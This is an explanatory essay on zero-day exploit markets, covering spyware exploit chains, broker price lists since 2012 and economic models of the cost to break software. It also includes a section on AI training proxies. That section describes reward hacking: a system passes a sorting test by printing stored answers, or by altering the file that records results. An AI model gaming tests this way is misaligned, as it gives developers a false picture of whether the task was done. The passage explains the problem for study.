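# Zero-day exploit prices as a measure of software security, and a comparable measure for AI proxies

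## Zero-day exploits and the claim made about their prices

A *vulnerability* is a flaw in software that an attacker could use. An *exploit* is working code that uses one or more vulnerabilities to achieve a specific result, such as reading the messages on a phone without the owner's knowledge. A *zero-day* is a vulnerability that the software's maker does not know of, or an exploit that uses one. The name refers to the zero days the maker has had to prepare a fix. Once the maker discloses or patches the flaw, it becomes an *n-day*, which attackers can still use on any device without the update.

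Only a minority of cyberattacks use zero-days, but these exploits matter to people whom a government or a well-funded group wants to watch, because no patch exists to stop them. Google attributed 18 of the 42 zero-days it tracked in 2025 to commercial surveillance vendors (firms that sell spyware to governments) and 15 to state-sponsored espionage groups, according to Decipher's news report *Google* (2026). Such figures include only the attacks that somebody noticed.

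A researcher who finds such a flaw can sell it to the software's maker, to a firm that resells it to governments, or to criminals. The largest public offers for attacks on phones now run to millions of dollars. Journalists and security specialists have often taken the growth of these offers as a sign that software is getting harder to break. Whether they are right depends partly on what buyers get for the price.

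### From first contact to control of a phone

In March 2023 Ahmed Eltantawy, a former Egyptian member of parliament, announced that he intended to run for president. Over the following months somebody repeatedly tried to put spyware on his phone. He became suspicious and asked Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, to examine it. *Predator in the Wires* (2023) reports the group's findings, and Google's *0-days exploited by commercial surveillance vendor in Egypt* describes the same attack.

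Some of the attempts were crude, such as text messages that imitated WhatsApp and links from a stranger who claimed to work for a human rights organisation. The more advanced attack needed no click. In August and September 2023, when Eltantawy's phone loaded certain websites over unencrypted HTTP, a device on the link between two Egyptian telecom networks intercepted the request and redirected the phone to a page that the attackers controlled. The page held harmless content and an invisible frame. If the visitor was the intended target, the attackers' site sent him on to a second server that hosted the exploits.

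The attackers then exploited three vulnerabilities. A flaw in Safari, the iPhone's browser, let them run their own code on the phone. A flaw in the validation of software signatures let malicious code bypass that check. A flaw in the kernel, the core of the operating system, gave them higher privileges. Finally, a small program determined whether to install the full spyware, a product called Predator. Google could not capture the complete spyware, but Citizen Lab obtained its first stage and matched it to a Predator sample from 2021. Citizen Lab attributes the network attack to the Egyptian government with high confidence, because Egypt is a known Predator customer and the intercepting device was located there.

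A set of exploits that together take an attacker from outside a device to control of it is a *full chain*. Attackers need a chain because a phone keeps its applications apart. Each application runs in a sandbox, a compartment with limited access to the rest of the device, and has to ask the owner's permission before it can read data elsewhere. Without this barrier any downloaded game could read all the owner's messages. Spyware cannot ask for permission without giving itself away. The usual chain, as Google's *Buying Spying* (2024) sets it out, therefore has three parts:

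- *remote code execution*, which starts the attacker's code running on the device, usually inside a sandbox;
- *sandbox escape*, which breaks out of that compartment;
- *local privilege escalation*, which obtains the full "root" privileges that the spyware needs.

The number of exploits an attack needs depends on how the attackers get into the phone. In 2021 the Italian vendor RCS Lab targeted iPhone users with a fake Vodafone application. Google's analysts believe that the attackers had the target's mobile data switched off, then sent a text message offering the application as a way to restore it. Installing the application put the attackers' code on the phone, so they needed only one privilege escalation exploit. The application carried six of these to suit different iPhone models, four of them n-days that others had already published. By contrast, a chain from the Spanish vendor Variston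 used six vulnerabilities against Samsung phones in 2022. Two of them already had patches. One patch had been in Google's Chrome browser for about four months, but Samsung's own browser ran on an older version of the same code, and the attackers made their link open in that browser.

A *zero-click* exploit needs no action by the victim, and buyers prize it because a wary target may never open a malicious link. The Israeli company NSO Group built one, known as FORCEDENTRY, that arrived through iMessage as a PDF file named as a GIF image. The phone processed the file automatically, and the first step of the attack exploited a flaw in the code that reads PDFs. Researchers recovered two of the exploits chained together in this attack and concluded that there must have been at least one more.

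An exploit chain stops working if the software's maker fixes any one of the flaws it uses. Spyware vendors plan for this. In a commercial proposal that leaked in 2022, the supplier Intellexa promised to replace any exploit that a patch disabled during the first year. The buyer of such a package pays for access over a period, and somebody has to keep finding new flaws to maintain that access.

### Who buys, and what each buyer wants

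Software makers buy vulnerabilities to fix them. Through a *bug bounty*, a maker pays researchers who report vulnerabilities in its software, then issues patches. Some other firms, such as the security company Trend Micro, also buy vulnerabilities to get them fixed. Trend Micro runs the Zero Day Initiative, which pays researchers for vulnerability information and works with the affected makers on repairs. Bounties generally pay far less than rival buyers do. Brian Gorenc, who led the initiative, told Dark Reading in *Bug Bounty Awards Climb as Software Security Improves* that it could still compete because its researchers can discuss their discoveries at conferences and take the credit. In the same article, Marten Mickos of HackerOne, which runs bounty programmes for other companies, said that most researchers sell to the defensive side and that a "bad" buyer has to offer twenty times more.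 Both men had programmes to promote, but they were right that sellers get more than money from a bounty, which complicates price comparisons.

A *broker* is a firm that buys exploits from researchers and resells them, mostly to governments and their contractors. Brokers want working products. Crowdfense, founded in 2017, asked for "previously unreported" full chains, then tested and improved them before offering them to selected institutional customers, according to SecurityWeek's *Research Firm Offers $3 Million for iOS, Android 0-Days*. By its own account, Crowdfense is interested only in exploits that let government agencies lawfully extract information from specific targets, and it rules out those that could damage critical systems. Brokers differ, and on 24 February 2026 the US Treasury and State Departments announced sanctions on a Russian broker network, Operation Zero, over the theft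 and resale of American trade secrets, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. The Treasury alleged that the firm had acquired at least eight cyber tools developed for the US government, the news outlet MeriTalk reported.

The spyware vendors sit between the brokers and the governments. They employ their own researchers and also get exploits from brokers and individuals. Google tracked around 40 such vendors in early 2024 and attributed to them 35 of the 72 zero-days that attackers were known to have used against its products since mid-2014. It regards the figure of 35 as a lower bound.

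Criminals want access that brings in money, and older flaws often provide it because so many devices run out-of-date software. On the underground forums that Trend Micro's *The Rise and Imminent Fall of the N-Day Exploit Market* covers, a zero-day typically costs more than $5,000 and loses most of its price once a patch appears. EngineerIT's *Half of dark web exploit listings target zero-day vulnerabilities* reports that the security company Kaspersky found an average price of $100,000 for exploits that run code remotely. Kaspersky also warned that the dark market is full of scams and that outsiders can seldom confirm that an exploit works, so asking prices there are unreliable.

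A software maker pays to learn of a flaw so that it can fix it. A broker's customers can use the flaw only while the maker doesn't know about it, so the broker pays for silence as well as for code, and Crowdfense's terms ask for "exclusive" capabilities. In the Egyptian case, the attackers also had a chain for Android phones, which began with a flaw in Chrome. A researcher independently reported that flaw to Google's bounty programme, and Google patched it on 5 September 2023. Google believes that Intellexa had been using it as a zero-day before then. The report made the flaw an n-day, and neither Intellexa nor its customers could have prevented that.

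The conflict also affects how much effort makers put into security. The security writer Bruce Schneier argues in *The Vulnerabilities Market and the Future of Security* that publishing flaws not only gets them patched but also leads makers, who fear bad press, to adopt better ways of developing software. He admits that this incentive is imperfect but thinks it the best available, and a market that pays people to keep flaws secret weakens it. In 2014 Dan Geer, another security specialist, proposed that the US government outbid every rival, perhaps tenfold, buy all the vulnerabilities on offer and publish them. A researcher who refused to sell would risk someone else finding the same flaw and selling it to the government, which would make his own copy worthless.

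### The claim that rising prices show progress

In April 2024 Crowdfense published a new price list that offered up to $7 million for an iPhone exploit, compared with $3 million in 2019. These were *advertised prices*, the sums that a buyer publicly says it will pay, usually as a maximum. A price list does not show the *paid price*, which is the amount a buyer paid in a documented sale.

News reports that week attributed the increase to better defences. 9to5Mac, a news site about Apple products, repeated TechCrunch's explanation that higher offers were a by-product of Apple, Google and others improving their security and patching faster. Paganini (2024), in *Crowdfense is offering a larger 30M USD exploit acquisition program*, wrote that payouts had gone up "because vendors have improved the security of their products", but gave no separate measurement of how hard the products had become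 to attack.

The idea had already appeared in January 2019, when the broker Zerodium raised its offers and Goodin (2019), writing for the technology site Ars Technica, took the higher prices as a sign of both growing demand and targets that were increasingly hard to compromise reliably. Schneier (2019), in *Prices for Zero-Day Exploits Are Rising*, quoted the passage and added that companies were paying ever more for exploits against "hard-to-break" systems. His complaint, however, was that buyers who wanted flaws fixed paid orders of magnitude less than buyers who wanted to use them.

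Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike, told Dark Reading that iPhone exploits cost so much because there were so few of them. Finding an exploit had become a full-time job, he said, whereas twenty years earlier a first-year student might have found one in a couple of hours. Zerodium's chief executive, Chaouki Bekrar, emphasized demand. He told the same publication that his government customers wanted to get into encrypted messaging apps, which were sometimes the only channel their targets used, and that the company had raised its prices "to reflect this strategic need". He agreed that exploitation was getting harder and slower, but said that more researchers were now looking for exploits.

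The inference goes from higher prices back to one of their possible causes. If makers *harden* their products, that is, change software or hardware so that whole classes of vulnerability become harder to use, researchers will need longer to build an exploit and will want more money for it, so brokers will have to raise their offers. But brokers would also have to raise them if governments wanted more exploits and the software had not changed. Goodin's sentence allows for both causes, while Paganini's includes only one.

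Events later in 2019 made the claim look less secure. In September, Zerodium for the first time offered more for an Android chain than for an iPhone chain. *Android exploits commanding higher price than ever before* (2019), a memo from CERT-EU, the computer emergency team of the EU institutions, suggested that Android's security might be improving faster, or that the increase might reflect the release of a new Android version that perhaps nobody had yet broken into. It also repeated Bekrar's explanation that many iPhone exploits were available, which was driving their price down. Eight months earlier, Alperovitch had attributed the high price of iPhone exploits to their scarcity. Both men may have been right at the time, but Zerodium's top offer for an iPhone chain was $2 million on both occasions, so that figure alone could not show whether iPhone exploits were scarce or plentiful.

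Makers sometimes state the claim in terms of cost. In October 2025 Apple wrote that two of its defences make mercenary spyware attacks "drastically more expensive and difficult to develop", and it adapted its bounty programme accordingly. Apple has an interest in saying so, but cost is the right quantity to ask about. The *cost to exploit* is the resources that an attacker of stated skill must expect to spend to obtain one working exploit of a stated kind. An exploit's price is at best indirect evidence of this cost.

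### Proxies, and the same problem in AI

Developers of AI systems face a similar problem with the tests and scores they train on. A *proxy* is a measurable stand-in for what somebody wants. Suppose a programmer needs a function that sorts any list of names, and checks the work with a test suite of three lists. A program that recognised those three lists and printed stored answers would pass every test without sorting anything. The test suite is the proxy, and scoring well on a proxy without doing what it was meant to measure is *reward hacking*. The term comes from AI training, in which a system receives a numerical reward for outputs that score well. Other proxies include automated graders and reward models, which learn to predict how people would rate an answer.

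*Proxy repair* means finding and fixing the flaws in a proxy that a system exploits or could exploit. In the sorting example, the programmer might generate new random lists for every test so that stored answers no longer help. A more capable system might then exploit another flaw, perhaps by altering the file that records the results.

A developer who has repaired many such flaws still does not know whether the next one will be harder to find, because a long list of repairs may only mean that the proxy was bad to begin with. Measuring the money, time or attempts needed to find one working hack would let the developer compare a proxy before and after repair and see whether repairs are keeping up with the systems that exploit it.

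Does a higher price for an exploit mean safer software? And could an equivalent measure work for AI proxies?

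## How a price could measure the cost of breaking software

In the early 2000s, long before brokers offered millions of dollars for attacks on phones, researchers proposed measuring security with prices. They were responding to a market in which customers could not tell a secure product from an insecure one, so makers gained little by investing in security. Schechter (2002), in *Quantitatively Differentiating System Security*, pointed out that customers paid for firewalls because they understood the benefit, while even experts had only crude ways to compare the security of two complex products. Counting security features did not help, because makers copied each other's features and all claimed to be the most secure. Oracle had promoted its products as "unbreakable", but researchers then reported new vulnerabilities in them.

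### An offer that nobody takes up

Stuart Schechter, then at Harvard University, proposed measuring a system's *cost to break*, which he defined as the "lowest expected cost for anyone to discover and exploit a vulnerability" in it. He took the idea from cryptographers, who judge a cipher by estimating what an adversary would spend on the cheapest equipment that could break it using the best known methods. A cipher that costs at least $1,000 to break can protect $100 from a thief who wants a profit, unless the thief can spread the cost over ten or more thefts.

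Nobody can calculate such a figure for a browser, because the cost depends on mistakes that nobody has found yet. Schechter proposed offering money and seeing who came forward. The company RSA had already done this, offering up to $200,000 to anyone who broke its encryption keys. Schechter thought the reward might have helped RSA's system become the industry standard, even though other systems rested on firmer mathematical assumptions.

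Under his scheme, a software maker promises a fixed reward for every new vulnerability and keeps fixing the ones people report until the reports stop. Suppose a $50,000 reward then goes unclaimed for a year. Anyone who expected to find a flaw for less than $50,000 had a reason to look, and anyone who already had one had a reason to sell it to the maker rather than to a criminal who offered less. The maker can therefore say that breaking its product costs at least $50,000, which is a *lower bound* on the cost.

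A completed purchase puts an *upper bound* on the cost of breaking a product. A firm can offer a reward for a working exploit against a competitor's product without the competitor's consent. If somebody accepts $20,000, a criminal could have bought the exploit for the same sum, so breaking that product costs at most $20,000 and probably less. Schechter wanted a trusted third party to confirm the purchase and keep the flaw secret, because otherwise the competitor would fix it and the firm would have paid to improve the competitor's security. If the lower bound for the firm's own product is higher than the upper bound for the competitor's, the firm has shown that its product is harder to break, at least until the competitor fixes that flaw.

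The researcher Rainer Böhme, quoted in Financial Cryptography's *The Market Price of a Vulnerability* (2006), credits Schechter's Harvard thesis with naming this measure the *market price of vulnerability*. Schechter's group distinguished it from the danger that a user faces. *Economics of Software Security* (Greenstadt, Malan and colleagues, 2005) measures a product's *security strength* by the expected cost of finding a vulnerability in it. The *security risk* of running the product also depends on how many adversaries there are and what they stand to gain. A bank and a hobbyist who run the same server software rely on the same security strength but face very different risks. Schechter's article *Toward Econometric Models of the Security Risk from Remote Attacks*, introduced in Schneier on Security's *Economics of Information Security*, is about security risk.

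### Bug auctions

A fixed reward is an expensive way to find the cost to break software. If a software maker offers $50,000 per flaw and most flaws cost $2,000 to find, it will overpay for many of them. To avoid this, *How to Buy Better Testing* (Schechter, 2002) proposes a reward that starts low, rises until somebody claims it, and then drops back to its starting level.

A tester who has found a flaw would like to wait for the reward to rise, but only the first person to report the flaw gets paid. Suppose one tester can find a flaw for $2,000 and the next most efficient tester would need $3,000. The first tester cannot safely wait until the reward passes $3,000, because the second would then have a reason to look for the same flaw. The reward at which somebody claims it should fall between the lowest cost and the second lowest. If many testers have similar skills, the reward will be close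 to the lowest cost.

Ozment (2004), in *Bug Auctions*, recognised this scheme as a type of auction. In a Dutch auction the price starts high and drops until a buyer accepts it. This scheme has one buyer and many sellers, so the price starts low and climbs until a seller accepts it. He illustrated it with an invented firm, SecureCompany, which offers at least $250 for any security flaw in its released product and raises the reward over time. (Ozment gives the rate as $1 a day, but his sums use $1 an hour.) Testers report four flaws, then none for thirty-two days, and the reward reaches $1,018. A competitor that offers no rewards advertises that nobody has found a flaw in its own product, and SecureCompany's sales collapse. SecureCompany responds by paying a third party to offer $100 for a flaw in the competitor's product, and somebody soon supplies one. The competitor had fewer known flaws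 because nobody was paying people to look for them.

Ozment supported the idea but found several ways the reward could differ from the cost. Testers have to learn a product before they can search it for flaws, and they bear that expense even if they find nothing. If this deters most of them, those who remain can wait for a higher reward with little fear that a rival will report the flaw first. Testers might also agree to hold back their reports until the reward reached some minimum, so he advised makers to keep the number of participants secret. An engineer inside the firm could plant subtle flaws for a partner outside to report. A maker whose reward had grown too large could also reset it by planting a flaw and having somebody report it, although Ozment expected the damage to its reputation to discourage this.

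The scheme could also do harm, because a tester who has collected the reward can sell the flaw to criminals and truthfully tell them that the maker knows about it but has not yet issued a patch. Ozment suggested withholding part of the reward if attackers use the flaw before the patch comes out. This deters such a sale only if the withheld part exceeds what the criminals would pay.

Eric Rescorla raised a deeper objection, doubting that finding flaws makes software safer. Auctions of this kind depend on some flaws being easier to find than others, so that testers compete for the easy ones and the next flaw costs more once the maker has fixed them. If discovery is random, testers need not fear that someone else will find the same flaw, and a rising reward may serve no purpose. Ozment's later dissertation found that people were discovering vulnerabilities in the operating system OpenBSD at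 a decreasing rate, and it found strong anecdotal evidence that people working independently do come across the same flaws. Both findings give the auction some support, though the rate could also have fallen because fewer people were looking.

### Contracts that pay if an exploit exists

Böhme compared these proposals with other kinds of market in *A Comparison of Market Approaches to Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (2006). In the abstract of his talk *Vulnerability markets* at the end of 2005, he had described the existing trade as "neither structured nor liquid", meaning that it had no common terms and few transactions. He favoured two alternatives, insurance against cyberattacks and a financial contract that he called an *exploit derivative*.

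The blogger ddanchev (2006) quotes Böhme's example of a contract on ssh, a program for logging in to other computers. The contract pays its owner €100 on 30 June 2006 if there is an exploit that gives a remote attacker full control through a precisely specified version of ssh. People can trade it until that date without anyone revealing a flaw. If it sells for €20, traders put the chance of such an exploit at about 20 per cent, ignoring interest and any premium for risk. A company that depends on ssh could buy contracts to offset its losses from an attack. A researcher who discovered a flaw could buy contracts cheaply, publish the flaw and collect the payout. A 2016 blog post by sirdarckcat revived the proposal partly because it would let researchers earn money without selling flaws to what the post calls "shady (and not-so-shady)" third parties.

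Böhme valued exploit derivatives as a timely indicator because people can trade them at any moment, so their prices respond quickly to news. But the price is a probability and is a poor measure of cost. A 20 per cent chance of an exploit could describe weak software that few people attack or strong software that many people attack. The contract also pays out only if somebody proves that an exploit exists, and a government with a secret exploit does not want to do that.

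Insurance and derivatives also share the problem that when most organisations run the same software, one exploit can produce claims from all of them at once. Holz (2008), in a post to the Dailydave mailing list, named monoculture and correlation among the obstacles to such a market. In *How Much Security is Enough to Stop a Thief?* (2003), Schechter and Smith warned insurers of the same problem and compared a large automated attack to a natural disaster.

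When Böhme wrote, another type of market already existed, in which firms such as iDefense paid researchers for vulnerabilities and warned their subscribers, who could then protect themselves before a patch appeared. Böhme noted that a year's subscription cost more than ten times the reward for one report, so a researcher's payment was a small part of what a flaw could earn. Kannan and Telang (2005), in *Market for Software Vulnerabilities?*, modelled such a firm and compared it with a public body like CERT, which receives reports from volunteers and then warns everyone. They concluded that an unregulated commercial firm almost always leaves society worse off, because it has an incentive to leak information about flaws, which exposes non-subscribers to attack and so makes a subscription more valuable. Society did better in their model if the firm could not leak.

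Their objection is more about the public good than measurement, but it also matters for using prices to measure security. What an intermediary will pay for a flaw depends on how it earns its money, so part of the price may have nothing to do with how hard the flaw was to find.

### A model of a single sale

An auction with published rules is far from the way most expensive exploits change hands. Usually one seller negotiates privately with one buyer, and a simple bargaining model shows what their price can reveal. Let C be the seller's cost and B the value of the exploit to the buyer. If B is greater than C, both can gain from a sale, and the total gain is B − C. Let b be the share of that gain that the seller obtains, a number between 0 and 1. The price is then:

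P = C + b(B − C)

The same equation can be written as P = (1 − b)C + bB, which makes the price a weighted average of cost and value. If b is 0, the seller recovers only the cost, so the price measures it exactly. If b is 1, the price equals the buyer's value and gives only an upper limit on the cost. In every real sale, b is between 0 and 1, and outsiders rarely know what it is.

C includes the researcher's labour, the expense of learning the target software and the cost of failed projects. If a project costs $250,000 and one in four succeeds, each working exploit has to bring in $1 million for the researcher to break even. C also includes legal risk, which a seller can estimate as the chance of punishment multiplied by its cost. Sanctions on brokers, such as those on Operation Zero, add to this risk. Stephen Sims, who teaches exploit writing and sells his own exploits, told Infosecurity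 Magazine in *The Murky Market for Zero-Day Bugs* that under the terms of sale a seller may not talk about the flaw afterwards and could wait up to six months for payment. A researcher who wants a public reputation, or needs the money now, will ask for more to accept these terms. A seller will also refuse any price below the best alternative offer, so a software maker that raises its bounty can push up brokers' prices without any change in the software.

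B depends on the targets the buyer can reach, on whether anyone else has the exploit, and on how long it will keep working. Schechter and Smith worked out a formula for a thief who uses one exploit against victim after victim. Write L for the gain from a successful attack, s for the chance of success, q for the chance of conviction and F for the cost of the punishment. Each attack then brings in sL − qF on average. Each attack also carries a chance d that defenders discover the method and the maker patches the flaw, which ends the series. The thief can expect to make 1/d attacks, so the exploit is worth:

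V = (sL − qF) / d

With illustrative figures of L = $100,000, s = 0.8, q = 0.01, F = $500,000 and d = 0.05, each attack brings in $75,000 on average, the thief can expect twenty attacks, and the exploit is worth $1.5 million. If better monitoring doubles d, the expected number of attacks falls to ten and the value halves to $750,000, although the exploit cost just as much to build. Halving the chance of success instead reduces the value slightly more, to $700,000, because the thief faces the same legal risk for half the expected loot.

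A government that spies on dissidents has no stolen goods to sell and may have no reason to fear prosecution, but d plays the same role. Each use of an exploit gives a group like Citizen Lab another chance to find it. Researchers can also shorten its life by rediscovering the flaw, as happened to Intellexa when one of them reported its Chrome flaw to Google. Exclusive exploits are worth more partly because a second customer's carelessness could expose them.

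### What happens to the price when security improves

The following figures are invented for illustration. Suppose an exploit costs $1 million to produce, the buyer values it at $5 million, and the two sides split the gain equally, so b is 0.5. The price is $1 million plus half of $4 million, or $3 million. The table shows how the price changes when the cost or value changes, and repeats the calculation for a weaker seller who gets only a tenth of the gain.

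| Illustrative case | Cost C | Value B | Price if b = 0.5 | Price if b = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $1M | $5M | $3M | $1.4M |
| Hardening doubles the cost | $2M | $5M | $3.5M | $2.3M |
| A richer buyer arrives | $1M | $6M | $3.5M | $1.5M |
| Hardening doubles the cost and shortens the exploit's life | $2M | $4M | $3M | $2.2M |

Suppose an exploit costs $1 million to develop and a buyer would pay up to $5 million for it. If the buyer and seller split the gain equally, the price is $3 million. Hardening the software so that the exploit costs twice as much to develop raises the price by only a sixth, to $3.5 million. A richer buyer willing to pay up to $6 million would raise it by the same amount, even though the software is no harder to break. Someone who sees only the price can't tell which of the two happened.

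The last row is the biggest problem for using prices to measure progress, because the maker has doubled the cost of attack and the price has not changed. This is quite plausible, since a maker that invests in hardening often gets better at detecting attacks and patching flaws too. In Schechter and Smith's formula, if each use becomes 25% more likely to expose the exploit, its value falls from $5 million to $4 million. Security improvements can even lower the price. If hardening raises the cost to $1.5 million and quicker patching reduces the value to $4 million, the price drops to $2.75 million.

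If hardening raised the cost to $6 million while the buyer still valued the exploit at $5 million, no sale would happen, so a record of completed sales leaves out the cases in which defence worked best.

A weaker seller makes the price more informative. With b at 0.1, doubling the cost raises the price by 64 per cent, while the richer buyer adds only 7 per cent. In the combined case, the price still rises by 57 per cent. The price still understates the improvement in each case but moves in the right direction.

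### When the price follows the cost

The seller's share is small when many sellers can deliver a comparable exploit, because a seller who asks for far more than the cost loses the sale to a rival. Schechter's rising reward was designed to create this competition. A researcher with the only working exploit chain for a new phone has no rivals and can ask for much more, particularly if several governments want it.

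Even when sellers compete, a change in demand can move the price of an exploit without any change in the software's security. Suppose that three equally reliable teams can produce the same exploit for $1 million, $1.2 million and $2.5 million. If buyers want one exploit, the cheapest team can charge just under $1.2 million. If they want two, the two cheapest teams can each charge just under $2.5 million, because the third team would lose money below that price. The price has roughly doubled, although neither the software nor any team's costs have changed. An analyst therefore needs stable demand, or a separate measure of it, before attributing a price rise to better security.

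The product must also stay the same. A broker that used to accept chains requiring a click and now wants only zero-click chains will pay more, even if neither kind has become harder to build. *Economic Factors of Vulnerability Trade and Exploitation* (Allodi, 2017) studied a Russian criminal forum where sellers offered standalone exploits, exploits inside packages of malicious software, and exploit kits that customers rented for between a week and a month. Renting made exploits cheaper to use but didn't change what they had cost to develop. An average price across these goods would rise or fall with the mix of goods.

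Finally, the figures have to come from real trades. Exploits are hard to advertise because revealing too much gives the exploit away, while revealing too little leaves buyers unable to judge it. Allodi, who spent about six months building a credible identity to get into the forum, found that it handled this problem fairly well for old vulnerabilities, which sellers could identify by their public reference numbers. In a sample of 50 posts, about half of the advertisements that gave such numbers showed evidence of a trade. The single advertisement for a zero-day drew 44 replies but showed no evidence of a trade. This is only one case, but an analyst who used its asking price might have counted a sale that never happened.

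A genuine offer or sale supports only one of Schechter's bounds, and each bound can fail. The lower bound from an unclaimed offer fails if somebody else pays more. In the illustrative example, a $2 million bounty would attract nobody who could sell the exploit to a broker for $3 million, even though the exploit costs only $1 million. Ozment acknowledged this exception and another for testers who prefer to use a flaw themselves. The bound also fails if few capable people know about the offer, trust the buyer to pay, or have access to the product. It also covers only the conditions that people tested. Ozment observed that makers often receive a flurry of new reports after release, because customers use the product in situations the testers did not anticipate.

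The upper bound from a completed sale is safer, but it can be very loose, as when an exploit that cost $1 million to develop sells for $3 million. The sale price can also be lower than the cost of developing the next exploit. As Ozment noted, a user may stumble on a flaw and accept $100 for it, but nobody can rely on such luck twice. A researcher whose buyer has withdrawn may sell at a loss because the money for the work is already spent. The price of a stolen exploit reflects the thief's expenses rather than the developer's.

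Selling the same exploit more than once causes a similar error. In December 2005 somebody discovered a flaw in the way Windows displayed a type of image file. Alexander Gostev of Kaspersky said that two or three competing groups of Russian hackers seemed to be selling an exploit for it at $4,000. Financial Cryptography took that sum as the price of the flaw, and so as a measure of Windows' security. An attacker who could buy a copy would have paid only $4,000, but a group that sold ten copies would have collected $40,000, so the exploit could have cost much more than $4,000 to develop.

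A broker's public price list is even harder to interpret. The advertised price is an upper bound on the cost if researchers have been selling at that price, but it may be a lower bound if nobody has. Crowdfense's offer of up to $7 million for an iPhone exploit could be either, because outsiders don't know whether anybody has accepted it.

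## Advertised broker prices for phone and browser exploits since 2012

The public record of these prices starts in March 2012, when Andy Greenberg of Forbes published a chart of what governments and their contractors were paying for zero-day exploits, based on conversations with people in the trade. Walton (2012), in *Shopping For Zero-Days*, posted the text to a mailing list. The highest range on the chart was $100,000 to $250,000, for iOS exploits, while Android exploits sold for $30,000 to $60,000. *Malware and Exploits on the Dark Web* (2022) repeats these figures but warns that they may not reflect true values, because many of the expensive deals probably take place between vetted, secretive buyers and sellers. Schneier wrote, in an essay reposted by Seenthis, that he did not believe the chart at first but had since become convinced.

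Greenberg's chart was a journalist's estimate of the market, and no buyer had committed to paying its prices. In November 2015, Zerodium became the first broker to publish a full list of its own offers. Its chief executive, Bekrar, joked that the first rule of the business was never to discuss prices publicly (Paganini, 2015, *Zerodium price list for secret Hacking methods*). Other brokers later published their prices too.

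The table below gives the highest advertised price for each product. Most of the figures come from news reports published at the time of the offer, such as Fortune (2016) on the Texan firm Exodus Intelligence, Cyber Defense Magazine's *Vulnerability research hub Crowdfense is willing to pay $3 Million for iOS*, and SecurityWeek's *Company Offering $30 Million for Android, iOS, Browser Zero-Day Exploits*. The 2026 Crowdfense prices come from *Edge Under Siege*, a report by Trend Micro's enterprise business, TrendAI, which took them from the broker's website in April. An asterisk marks a weaker figure, taken from *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* (2026), a secondary compilation of about 150 prices from the press, court records, leaks and brokers' pages. A dash means the table has no offer for that product.

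| Date | Buyer | iPhone | Android | Browser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2012 | Various (Forbes estimate) | $250,000 | $60,000 | $200,000* (Chrome or Internet Explorer) |
| November 2015 | Zerodium | $500,000* | $100,000 | $80,000 (Chrome) |
| August 2016 | Exodus Intelligence | $500,000 | – | – |
| September 2016 | Zerodium | $1.5M* | – | – |
| January 2019 | Zerodium | $2M | $2M* | $500,000* (Chrome) |
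| 2019 | Crowdfense | $3M | $3M | $1.5M* (Chrome on Windows) |
| September 2019 | Zerodium | $2M | $2.5M | $500,000 (Chrome) |
| September 2023 | Operation Zero | $20M | $20M | – |
| April 2024 | Crowdfense | $7M | $5M | $3.5M (Safari) |
| August 2025 | Operation Zero | $2.5M* | $2.5M* | – |
| August 2025 | Advanced Security Solutions | $20M* (any smartphone) | $20M* (any smartphone) | – |
| April 2026 | Crowdfense | $7M | $5M | $3.5M (Safari) |

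The sources conflict on Zerodium's first iPhone price, which is listed as $150,000 on Paganini's site and $500,000 in the compilation. The larger figure is more plausible, because two months earlier Zerodium had offered a million dollars for an attack on iOS 9, then the newest version. The $1.5 million price for September 2016 is better supported, because Security Affairs later described a Zerodium list with the same top price, and Zerodium raised its price from that level in January 2019.

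### How fast the offers rose

The simplest calculation takes the top iPhone price on the Forbes chart, $250,000, and the top iPhone price on Crowdfense's list of 2024, $7 million. The second is 28 times the first. For a price that grows from P₀ to P₁ in t years, the average annual growth is:

g = (P₁ / P₀)^(1/t) − 1

A 28-fold increase over twelve years gives a g of about 32 per cent a year. Inflation accounts for little of this growth. US consumer prices rose by roughly 37 per cent over the period, so $250,000 in 2012 was worth about $340,000 in 2024 money. Adjusted for inflation, the increase is about twentyfold, or 29 per cent a year.

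The result depends heavily on the choice of endpoints, as the next table shows.

| Comparison | Multiple | Years | Growth a year, before inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone, Forbes 2012 to Crowdfense 2024 | 28 | 12 | 32% |
| iPhone, Forbes 2012 to Crowdfense 2026 | 28 | 14 | 27% |
| iPhone, Zerodium, November 2015 to January 2019 | 4 | 3.1 | 56% |
| iPhone, Zerodium, November 2015 to September 2019 | 4 | 3.8 | 44% |
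| iPhone, Crowdfense, 2019 to 2024 | 2.3 | 5 | 18% |
| Android, Forbes 2012 to Crowdfense 2024 | 83 | 12 | 45% |
| Android, Crowdfense, 2019 to 2024 | 1.7 | 5 | 11% |

Zerodium's two rows use the same pair of prices, $500,000 and $2 million. The offer stayed at $2 million after reaching it in January 2019, so extending the period beyond that date lowers the calculated growth rate. Crowdfense's rows are the best test of growth after 2019, because one firm made both offers, and they show much slower growth than the twelve-year average. After inflation, Crowdfense's Android price rose by about 6 per cent a year.

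*Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* cites an estimate by Dellago, Simpson and Woods (2022) that brokers' published maximum prices grew by about 44 per cent a year, well above 32 per cent. At 44 per cent a year, $250,000 would grow to about $20 million in twelve years. Only Operation Zero and Advanced Security Solutions have advertised iPhone prices that high, and Operation Zero has since cut its offer.

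The estimate is still compatible with the table, since Zerodium's iPhone price grew at 44 per cent a year over one period and the Android price at 45 per cent over another. The average depends on which price lists it includes and how it matches each product with its successor. The compilation gives neither, so the 44 per cent estimate is better read as a rate for the years up to 2022 than as a trend to project forward.

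### What each price was for

Calculating a growth rate assumes that buyers wanted the same thing in the first and last years. *Shopping For Zero-Days* describes each 2012 figure as the price of a single hacking technique, assuming that it was sold exclusively, worked on the latest version of the software, and was not reported to the software's maker. Greenberg adds that buyers would sometimes need to combine several techniques to make an attack work. He does not say whether the victim had to click on anything.

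Zerodium's iPhone offers were for a remote *jailbreak*, an attack from a distance that removes the phone's built-in restrictions. In the price list that Security Affairs described, Zerodium offered up to $1.5 million for a jailbreak that needed no action by the victim and up to $1 million for one that did. In January 2019, as Schneier noted, those prices rose to $2 million and $1.5 million. The Android offer of September 2019 was for a zero-click full chain with *persistence*, meaning the attackers keep access after the phone restarts.

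By 2019, an "iOS exploit" had to meet far stricter requirements than in 2012. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics* (2026) lists remote reach, reliability, low risk of detection and support for particular software versions among the features that buyers pay the highest prices for. It describes brokers' figures as "prices for exclusive, working capability", not for a bug in the abstract.

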